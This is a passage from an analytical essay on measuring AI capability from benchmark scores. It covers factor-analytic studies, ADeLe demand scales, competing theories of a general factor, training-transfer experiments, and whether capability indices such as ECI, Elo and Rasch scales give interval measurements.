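| Correlated factors | Six abilities that may correlate | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus six unrelated benchmark-specific ones | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific abilities may correlate | 0.77 | 0.04 |

The bifactor structure predicted answers better than one general factor did (AUC 0.95 versus 0.90), so a model's results on a benchmark seem to depend on more than its general ability. But a structure with six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95. A model's answers to some MATH questions help predict its answers to others, and its GPQA results probably add little. A high AUC therefore can't show whether the benchmarks share a general factor.

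The correlations between benchmarks are more informative. If the six abilities were unrelated, models that do well on MATH would be no better than others at GPQA. The independent structure fit these correlations poorly, with a median CFI of only 0.31. The single factor fit better, at 0.70, but was still far below the usual 0.95. A good description of these scores therefore has to account for both what the benchmarks share and how they differ. It is uncertain how much the differences matter, because the independent structure's AUC was higher than the single factor's by 0.05 on average but by only 0.03 when Hardy and colleagues compared medians.

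The results do not settle how the general and specific abilities are related, because the hierarchical structure did almost as well as the bifactor one. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure partly because it is simple and easy to interpret, but they note that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data. Nobody has checked whether this also happens with language models.

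The 0.73 for correlated factors is puzzling, because independent factors are the special case in which all the correlations are zero. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures can overfit, and problems in estimating the abilities might also explain the result. The result is therefore hard to read as evidence that the six abilities are unrelated.

Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. The flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit does not prove that each benchmark measures a distinct ability.

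None of the six structures achieved local independence between questions. They all underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related, except for MuSR and IFEval, where they overestimated the connection. Hardy and colleagues suspect that some of the training that improves models' instruction following makes them slightly worse at informal reasoning.

A separate analysis divided the variance in benchmark scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor, roughly whoever submitted the model, accounted for 8.6%, compared with 4.2% for the model's architecture and 1.9% for its type of tuning. The contributor's share isn't just noise, because models from one contributor often have in common training data and methods that the leaderboard doesn't record, and these can affect their capabilities.

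Many of the leaderboard's entries are also variants of a few base models, so its 4,287 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,287 unrelated models would. When Hardy and colleagues adjusted for influences like these and ranked the models by the general factor, the order was broadly similar to the leaderboard's (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

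### Choosing the dimensions in advance: ADeLe

Factor analysis derives dimensions from differences between the models in a sample. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead chose 18 dimensions beforehand, drawing on theories of cognition. The dimensions in their system, ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), include attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different fields.

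A language model rates how much of each ability a question demands, on a scale from 0 (almost none) to 5 or more. On most of the knowledge scales, level 3 means high-school knowledge and level 5 means graduate knowledge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with 289,944 ratings in total.

The researchers then test AI models on the questions. For each scale, they take the questions where no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate against the demand level, and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 levels form the model's profile. Adding another model doesn't change the existing profiles, whereas ECI values shift when Epoch adds data.

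The ADeLe Team used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. For new questions from tasks in the predictor's training data, the AUC averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. For questions from tasks outside the training data, it averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. These figures can't be compared with the 0.95 in *AI Cartography*, which used different questions and models. The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is the more important result, because users often want to know how a model will do on work that nobody has tested it on.

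These predictions suggest that the ratings capture much of what makes a question hard for AI, but not that models have 18 separate abilities. If questions that are demanding on one scale are usually demanding on others, a few scales might predict nearly as well. The ADeLe Team argues that many dimensions predict better than one. But in discussing a rival set of scales from the OECD, the team also says that the initial choice of dimensions matters little as long as researchers then check which ones predict performance, which would make the number 18 a design choice.

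The ADeLe Team has two main objections to studies that find one to three factors. The first is that the population of AI models keeps changing, while the structure of human abilities is stable. An ability can appear as a factor only if the models in the sample differ in it. If every model writes fluent English and none can learn to drive, neither ability will produce a factor. The second is that the tests are not diverse enough. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, whereas the team says Epoch's analysis relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

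Both objections seem right, but a third is less convincing. The team calls it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three capabilities and also that their abilities are "jagged", meaning very uneven across tasks. Suppose every model is far better at algebra than at reading clocks, and newer models are better at both. Each model's abilities are then very uneven, yet a single number ranks all the models correctly. Users can't predict from that number alone that a model will misread a clock, but a profile like ADeLe's helps them do so.

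### Why the counts differ

The choice of models can change the result even if the tests stay the same. Suppose four old and four new models take a mathematics test and a coding test.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Old 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Old 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Old 4 | 30 | 30 |
| New 1 | 70 | 70 |
| New 2 | 70 | 80 |
| New 3 | 80 | 70 |
| New 4 | 80 | 80 |

The correlation between the two tests is exactly zero among the four new models and among the four old ones. In each group, the first component accounts for only 50% of the variance, the lowest possible share for two tests. Across all eight models, however, the correlation is 0.96 and the first component accounts for 98%, because the new models score about 50 points higher on both tests. One number is therefore enough to compare an old model with a new one, but choosing among the new models requires both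 scores.

Real samples often span several generations of models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component accounts for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. When he split the models by release date and used four of the benchmarks, the share was 92% for the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the seven from the following months, and 64% for the four from September 2024 onwards. He interprets the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

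That may be happening, but the evidence is very weak. With only four models, even four unrelated tests would typically produce, by chance, a first component that explains around 60% of the variance. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

A narrow set of tests also favours a single dimension. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that explains 95% of the variance for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The tasks may need much the same skills, but a study of cybersecurity alone can't show how it relates to, say, medicine. By contrast, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found several skill-like factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and also found that many of the benchmarks overlap. Tests of behaviour can add dimensions that tests of capability miss. For example, Fonseca Rivera and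 colleagues found three factors in safety benchmarks.

Benchmark names are a poor guide to how varied a set of benchmarks is. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those their questions demand. SciBench had the most overlap, but only 40% of the abilities on either list were on both. Nine benchmarks had no overlap.

Missing scores also affect how many dimensions a study finds. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of their table, so gaps can hardly have affected their result. Krakauer had only 42% of the possible scores for his 39 models, and leaving out models with gaps reduced the sample to 19. Leaving out incomplete models can bias the sample towards those that developers tested widely, while filling gaps the way Epoch did can hide unusual strengths and weaknesses.

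Finally, some methods can easily miss a smaller dimension when another is large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks with data from Artificial Analysis. As in Zhu's study, parallel analysis suggests one factor, which here accounts for 75% of the variance. But a second dimension is hard to detect with parallel analysis when the first is this large. In Zhu's data, the total variance is 12, and the first component leaves only 2.47 for the other 11 components. The second component would probably need more than half of that to exceed what random tables produce. A real but modest difference, such as Claude's strength in agentic work, would fail this test even if it appeared on every relevant benchmark.

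## Why scores rise together, and whether a real trait explains it

Even if a single factor described a table of benchmark scores perfectly, something other than a single ability might have caused the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), retell an extreme example from 1978 in which people toss coins and an analyst records heads as right answers and tails as wrong ones. The resulting table fits the Rasch model perfectly, although no ability produced it.

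The model fits the coin tosses because it can assign everyone the same ability. Unlike coin tosses, benchmark scores are correlated, so something must connect them. Psychologists have argued for over a century about what connects people's test scores, and they have at least three explanations.

### One ability, many small ones, or abilities that help each other

Spearman's explanation was that every mental test draws on one general ability, which he called g. In his model, a person's score is the sum of a part from g and a part specific to the test. He later described g as a kind of mental energy. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that researchers have since proposed many things that g might be, including processing speed, working memory and brain size. There is good evidence that these matter for intelligence, but psychologists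 have not agreed that any one of them is its single cause.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice throws to imitate test scores. He argued that Spearman's evidence was consistent with a general ability but did not require one. He developed this into a theory that the mind has many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a sample of them. Under this theory, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

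Suppose there are 100 such abilities, all with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the 50 abilities that the test happens to need. The variance of each score is then 50. A second test, which draws its own random 50, will on average share 25 abilities with the first, and only these contribute to the covariance. The expected correlation is therefore

25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

The overlap varies by chance, but most pairs of tests share between 20 and 30 abilities, so most correlations lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Every test correlates clearly with every other, even though the 100 abilities are statistically independent.

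Thomson's theory can also reproduce the finer pattern of correlations that a general factor predicts. If one test needs a share pᵢ of all the abilities and another needs a share pⱼ, their expected correlation is √pᵢ × √pⱼ, which has the same form as the reflective model's λᵢλⱼ, with √pᵢ as the loading. Tests that need 81, 64, 49 and 36 of the 100 abilities will on average have the same correlations as the four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the earlier example, and so satisfy the same equalities between products of correlations. A factor analyst would find a general factor, but it would only stand for the sum of all 100 abilities, and two people could have the same sum with quite different strengths.

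Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A follow-up paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, concludes that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections that psychologists have raised to Thomson's theory. The theory predicts that complex tests should have the highest loadings on g, but some very narrow tests also have high loadings. Some tests that seem unrelated, such as visual search and memory search, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes impairs one specific skill, but if skills drew on shared abilities, damage to those abilities should impair many.

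These objections don't directly apply to AI models, and the basic idea seems plausible for them. A physics benchmark and a coding benchmark both require a model to read long instructions, do algebra, track intermediate results and give the answer in the right format. A model that is better at any of these will tend to score higher on both.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a better short-term memory, for example, learns better strategies, which let her use her memory more efficiently. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Good lakes may have clearer water, more fish and more plants than bad ones because each of these supports the others, not because of a single "lake quality".

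They borrow an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop growing by itself. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each person's limits Kᵢ independently, with an average of 3, and set every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. An average ability would stop at 3 on its own, but it reaches 12 because each of the 15 others adds 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. Someone with a high limit for one ability ends up a little better at all 16, and the final abilities correlate at about 0.5. A one-factor model fits these simulated scores well, even though the simulation contains no g. The correlations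 remain positive if the values of Mᵢⱼ vary and some are slightly negative.

### One ability or separate work in each domain

In its 2025 essay on benchmark scores, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and work on one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all the abilities.

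AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

In the contingent world, benchmark scores also have a common cause, but it lies outside the AI model. Suppose that half the variance on every benchmark comes from how much money and effort the developer put in, and the other half is specific to the benchmark. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.5, and the reflective equation will fit perfectly. The latent variable η will be the developer's effort, so an estimate of it will reflect the company more than any ability inside the AI model.

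Epoch AI considers the second component in its benchmark data slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its Claude models became very good at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. But this is evidence only against the extreme version of the deep world, in which only general ability matters. In Spearman's model, each score depends on both general ability and a factor specific to that test. A developer could improve the specific factor while general ability still explained most of the differences between models.

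Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is perhaps stronger evidence, since a company that could improve everything at once would have less reason to buy separate training tasks for each industry. Epoch AI points out that this isn't conclusive either, because training on those tasks may also improve models on other tasks.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that one possibility for a deeper factor is the longest stretch of text over which a model can reason coherently. The essay also notes that the logarithm of METR's time horizon correlated strongly with ECI until METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. This correlation is weak evidence that the two measure the same ability, because both rise from one generation of models to the next, and any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate.

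In the 2025 essay, Epoch AI proposed testing this by finding an unusual benchmark whose questions have not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores follow general capability. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world, a skill that no developer has invested in should lag behind. Outsiders don't know what developers trained a model on, so it is hard to tell which benchmarks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make gaps look more common than they are.

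Two results suggest that some reasoning ability carries over to unfamiliar material. Models have improved at Epoch's puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, although developers probably didn't train them on that game. On MirrorCode, where models must rebuild large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. These results don't show how far the ability carries over, since a new puzzle game resembles other puzzle games, and programming languages have much in common.

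Forecasts depend heavily on which of the two worlds is real. In the deep world, a breakthrough in one area will bring progress in others without extra spending. In the contingent world, according to Epoch AI, developers have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. Progress can still be broad, but only while they can afford it.

### Whether the general factor is just model size

Unlike people, language models vary in their number of parameters, which developers choose, and models with more parameters generally do better on most tasks. Kearns argues that a factor found in benchmark scores can therefore reflect model size and be mistaken for a capability. He points to the broad comprehension factor found by Burnell and colleagues, which correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's study, however, size explained only about 25% of the variance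 in the general factor.

Ordinary factor analysis already separates capabilities from errors specific to one test. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, also separates the effect of size from the rest of a capability. In words, it assumes that

capability = effect of size + everything else about the model

score = weighted sum of capabilities + error specific to the test

Kearns measures a model's size by the logarithm of its parameter count, so each doubling has the same effect. To account for guessing and for scores that level off near 100%, Kearns first converts each score with the inverse of a logistic curve that has a guessing floor.

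He applied the model to 4,395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Scores on the subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he removed what model size could predict. Size therefore explains part of why the scores rise together, but models of the same size still tend to be good or bad at many subtasks at once, perhaps because their training data differed in quality.

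In an ordinary linear factor analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them as simple parsing and counting, reasoning with some understanding of meaning, and keeping track of several steps. He concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

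His own results don't support this conclusion. When he converted the scores with the logistic curve but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The conversion therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. The model's factors can also correlate, so a more general ability could still lie behind them.

The comparison of fit is mixed as well. These are the results for the two models that used the converted scores:

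| Measure | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The last two measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), improve when a statistical model makes the data more probable and worsen with each extra parameter. Both are clearly better when the model includes size. But a low AIC may mostly reflect that a language model's size helps predict its scores, which would also be true if size worked by raising a real general ability.

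Kearns then tested whether the capabilities in his structured model predicted scores on a subtask he had left out. He fitted the predictions to the weakest 80% of language models and tested them on the strongest 20%. The mean squared error on the converted scale was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.56 for model size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference between their average errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference comes from one subtask, which asks when someone could have visited a place.

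The much larger error when predicting from size alone is more informative, because it shows that models' scores on other subtasks contain useful information that their size doesn't. A capability estimate based on those scores therefore measures more than size.

Even a factor that closely tracked model size might represent a real ability. Among children, age explains most of the differences in height, but height is still a real property and affects what they can reach. If size increases an ability and the ability increases scores, removing the effect of size also removes part of the ability. Kearns writes that his data are observational and can't establish causation. He suggests intervening on the models themselves to do that.

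### What training experiments can show

An experimenter can train one copy of a model on mathematics, leave another unchanged, and compare their scores in law, coding and other subjects. The copies have the same size, developer and original training data, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores.

The explanations above can all produce correlations of about 0.5, but they predict different results for an experiment in which training raises the score on one test by one standard deviation.

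| Explanation | What the training improves | Average gain on another test |
|---|---|---|
| A single ability, with equal loadings | The general ability | 1 standard deviation |
| Thomson's 100 abilities | All 50 abilities that the trained test needs, equally | 0.5 |
| Mutualism, with the values from the simulation | The limit of one ability | 0.17 |
| Separate work in each domain | The trained domain only | 0 |

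The value is 0.5 because the second test uses, on average, half of the improved abilities. In the mutualism model, raising one limit Kᵢ by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19, a sixth as much.

Gains on other tests are therefore not enough to show that there is a single ability, since Thomson's theory and mutualism also predict them. A lack of gains doesn't rule out a single ability either, because the training may have improved only what is specific to the trained test, as when a model is trained on questions much like those of one benchmark. The pattern of gains over many experiments is better evidence. If one ability causes all the scores and training acts through it, then training on mathematics and training on law should both improve the other tests in the same proportions, set by those tests' loadings. In Thomson's theory, the gain on another test depends on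 which abilities it shares with the trained one. Under mutualism, training on mathematics can improve physics scores more than training on physics improves mathematics scores.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. Because these models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, using different methods to train copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. The gains carried over well to other domains with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches them to imitate worked solutions, often lost general abilities.

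So whether progress carries over depends on the training method as well as the subject. The copies trained by imitation got better at mathematics without a matching improvement elsewhere, which is hard to explain if a single ability determines all the scores. The copies trained with reinforcement learning are closer to what we would expect in the deep world, but they may have learned something fairly simple that helps on many tests, such as checking an answer before giving it. That would be a common cause, although probably not what most people mean by general capability.

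Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained language models with reinforcement learning in six domains. The models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science when trained in other domains, but improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those domains directly. The first three domains are common in pretraining text, and the other three are rarer.

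This pattern doesn't fit a single ability, since training that raised it should also have helped with logic puzzles, or completely separate domains, since mathematics, coding and science did gain from training in other domains. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models better at using skills they already have, so how far the gains carry over would depend on what the models learned earlier. But both experiments used models much smaller than the best commercial ones, and larger models might generalise more. Epoch AI wrote in August 2026 that it was still unclear how well reinforcement learning generalises to tasks far from the training data, especially tasks whose results are hard to check.

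### Realism, operationalism and instrumentalism

Even with perfect experiments, researchers would see only scores and how they change, not the trait itself, so they also disagree about what a latent variable is. Realists think it exists whether or not anyone measures it. Operationalists think it is just the procedure for calculating it, and instrumentalists treat it as a tool to be judged by its usefulness.

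Borsboom and colleagues defend realism with an argument about mistakes. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and a psychologist concludes that he is more intelligent. In latent-variable theory, she may be wrong, and she can calculate how likely that is. But she can be wrong only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent. If intelligence were just the score, John would be more intelligent by definition.

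The same argument applies to ECI. A realist can ask what lies in a model's 90% interval if not its real capability. A good answer for the older bootstrap intervals is that they describe only how much the calculated number changes when Epoch resamples its data. That answer is harder to give for the newer Bayesian intervals because, as Borsboom and colleagues point out, a Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution for where the true value lies, and so assumes that a true value exists.

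The best case for realism about AI is that a real ability would explain why capability numbers predict results they weren't designed to predict. If a number based on existing benchmarks correctly predicted how models would do in a secret game, a real ability would be a natural explanation. Realism also gives researchers something to look for, such as the length of text over which a model can reason. But realism doesn't settle how many abilities there are. Borsboom and colleagues note that a statistical model with one continuous factor and one with two types of test-taker can produce the same correlations. In the earlier table of four old and four new AI models, one factor accounted for almost all the variance, but two types, "old" and "new", would fit the scores just as well.

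Operationalism, which goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927, holds that a concept means the same as the operations used to measure it. Borsboom's chapter *Latent variables* opens with a related warning from the psychologist B. F. Skinner that the trouble begins when people turn the adjective "able" into the noun "ability". For an operationalist, versions 4 and 5 of the Artificial Analysis index measure two different things, and there is no further fact for the company to get right. This is a sensible way to read an index with fixed weights, and it prevents people from treating a high score as proof of an ability that nobody tested.

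But operationalism conflicts with much of what latent-variable methods are for. In adaptive testing, two models answer different questions, and the evaluator compares their abilities on one scale. According to Borsboom and colleagues, an operationalist can't make sense of this, because different questions would measure different abilities. An operationalist reading of ECI has the same problem, since ECI compares GPT-4 with much newer models that were tested on mostly different benchmarks. An operationalist could reply that the whole procedure, including the statistical linking, is the operation that defines ECI. But then every added benchmark would define a new quantity, and Epoch couldn't say that the new data had improved its estimate of the old one.

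Instrumentalists can accept all these methods without claiming that the trait exists. Ho and colleagues come close to this position when they defend their single number as useful, and the price index in *The Price of Intelligence* works the same whether or not η is real. An advantage of this position for AI is that people can check usefulness directly, for example by testing whether the number predicts scores on next month's benchmarks.

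Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalism can't explain why the tool works, or why anyone should use the weights from a latent-variable model rather than others. The second objection seems weaker for AI than for psychology, because an instrumentalist can compare several sets of weights on new benchmarks and keep the ones that predict best. The first objection matters more, because a user who doesn't know why a number works can't tell when it will stop working. If ECI predicts well only because developers work on everything at once, it may become a poor guide once they specialise.

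### A factor between models need not exist inside one

Realists must also say where the trait exists. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor found by comparing people describes differences between them and need not exist within any one person. In their example, Albert Einstein takes an intelligence test and has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, holds the numbers in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence as a separate step. General intelligence may explain why Einstein scores higher than another person without being a process in Einstein's head.

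This gap is statistically possible. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which some people's internal structure had one factor, some had two and some had more. A model with only one or two factors fitted extremely well when all these people were compared at a single point in time, even though most of them did not have that structure individually.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind latent-variable models are. If Weinberger is right, a factor found only by comparing AI models doesn't yet count as a cause of any model's scores.

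For AI, this means that two models with an ECI of 150 need not have anything in common internally. One might solve a mathematics problem by working through it, and the other by recalling a similar one. A general factor that accounts for half the variance between models also doesn't imply that half of a particular model's success comes from general ability. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of height. Genes may account for 90% of the differences in height between people, but that doesn't mean 90% of one person's height comes from genes.

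They contrast intelligence with height in another way. If Einstein wore platform shoes, he could reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could, so changing one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. Psychologists can't check whether the same is true of intelligence, because nobody knows how to make Einstein as intelligent as John and then test him again.

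AI researchers can come much closer to doing this. They can save copies of a model throughout training, test each copy on the same benchmarks, and check whether the scores rise in the pattern that separates weak models from strong ones. They can also start from one copy and train it further in different ways. If a single model's scores change along the same general factor that separates models from each other, that is evidence that the factor describes something within the model. If mathematics improves first in one model and coding in another, or if each improves only with its own training data, the factor describes the population of models better than it describes any one model.

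## Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability

A capability number can rank AI models correctly without showing how much better one is than another. Claims that AI progress is speeding up, or that a new model is a big step, depend on the size of those differences.

### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. The winner may beat the runner-up by a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in what is measured. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point where water freezes. A ratio scale, such as temperature in kelvins or time in minutes, also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another.

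Suppose the best AI models of three successive years score 100, 110 and 120, a steady gain of 10 points a year. Squaring the scores and dividing by 100 gives 100, 121 and 144, so the yearly gain rises from 21 points to 23. Taking logarithms instead makes the yearly gain shrink. All three versions rank the models identically, so if the original scores are only ordinal, none of the versions is more correct than the others. An interval scale allows only conversions that multiply by a constant and add another, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and these keep steady progress steady.

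Gregory Lewis gives an extreme example in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, using a count of how many models the best one has overtaken. A developer that releases one large upgrade raises the count by one, but releasing the same improvement in 100 small instalments raises it by 100, which looks like a burst of progress.

Benchmark percentages are on a ratio scale as long as they are used only to count right answers. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test has answered 50% more questions correctly than one who gets 4, but few people would call her 50% better at mathematics.

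### The link function sets the intervals

Item response theory and the Epoch index both use a link function to turn scores into distances on a capability scale. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. Four possible link functions give these distances, each in its own units:

| Link function | Position of a score p | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
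| Logistic | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Log-log | −ln(−ln p) | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| Clipped linear | p | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |

Gains at high scores count for more under the log-log curve, which approaches 100% slowly, than under the complementary log-log curve, which approaches it quickly. The three models keep the same order under every curve. But if they came out a year apart, progress in the second year was 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast as in the first, depending on the curve.

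Ho and colleagues fitted their data with both the logistic curve and a clipped linear curve, a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, so the two fit almost equally well.

For long-run trends, the choice may not matter much. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks by ECI, so the trends look similar even if the intervals are discarded. The choice matters more near the top of a benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a simple model in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. A clipped line with the same slope at the midpoint would give an ECI of about 170 for the 95% score. The 6-point difference is larger than the stated error because that error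 was calculated for a logistic curve.

With enough data, extreme results can show which link function fits better. Chess ratings once used a curve based on the normal distribution, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than it predicted, so the logistic curve replaced it. AI benchmarks provide far fewer results for this kind of test, and scores near 0% or 100% are noisy.

### Chess ratings and winning odds

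The Elo system, in its logistic form, predicts player A's average result against player B as

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a player's rating, a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected result of 0.64, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength s instead of an Elo rating R. Leaving draws aside, A beats B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). Strength is on a ratio scale, because a player with strength 0 always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Since s = 10^(R/400), strength doubles with about every 120 Elo points. A player who gains 120 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength. Both scales predict the same results, so we can't tell from the results whether the player's skill is growing linearly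 or exponentially.

The Rasch model is the Elo formula with a question as the opponent. An AI model that scores 50% on a benchmark has odds of 1 to 1 against its questions, and one that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so the first has twice the winning odds. In chess, winning odds are close to what people mean by being good at the game, but Lewis argues that this isn't true of most work. If one AI model beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding.

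The odds of winning also depend on how well the contest detects differences between competitors. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and that both apply for many jobs. Recruiters who can detect a 1% difference will nearly always choose Alice, while those who notice only differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. Her rating as an applicant will be far above his in the first case and barely above it in the second, although their productivity is the same in both.

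### Michell's challenge and the Rasch reply

The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that psychometricians assume, without showing it, that the traits they measure are quantities. In a classical IQ test, for example, psychologists rank people by their total scores and spread the ranks over a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 takes someone from the 16th percentile to the 50th, and the step from 130 to 145 takes someone from about the 98th to the 99.9th. Both steps are 15 points because psychologists chose that curve, so their equal size isn't evidence that they are equal gains in intelligence.

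The Rasch model assumes that an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Followers of Rasch reply that data can contradict this assumption, so a test whose results fit it has some claim to an interval scale.

But AI benchmarks often fail this test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, rejected equal slopes on all eight of their safety benchmarks. If one question has a slope of 0.5 and another a slope of 2, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6 on the first and by 7.4 on the second. An evaluator could keep only questions with equal slopes. But Lewis points out that the resulting scale would still measure the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly, and mathematical ability might not rise in step with those odds.

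Mokken scaling makes weaker assumptions. It requires only that a model's chance of success on each question rises with ability, and the curve relating the two can have a different shape for each question. More datasets will satisfy these assumptions, but the resulting scale is only ordinal.

Michell also raised a puzzle about perfectly precise questions. Suppose ten questions each have a sharp threshold, so that every model above it succeeds and every model below it fails. The answers then show which thresholds a model has passed but not how far apart they are. It seems odd that making the questions perfectly precise should remove the interval scale. Lewis suggests in reply that such questions may be less informative than ones where the chance of success rises gradually, because a gradual rise also shows how far a model is from the threshold. This works only if success is unpredictable because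 of how ability operates and not because of errors in the test.

Schools have faced a similar problem in tracking children's progress over many years. No single test suits both a seven-year-old and a fifteen-year-old, so test builders join tests for different ages into one scale, much as Epoch joins benchmarks. According to Lewis, some methods of joining them make children's progress seem to accelerate, others make it seem to stall, and there is little evidence to show which is right. School test builders face this problem even though they may have far more data than Epoch.

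### METR's time horizon

METR avoids part of this problem by measuring how hard a task is in minutes. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits this curve to an AI model's results:

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

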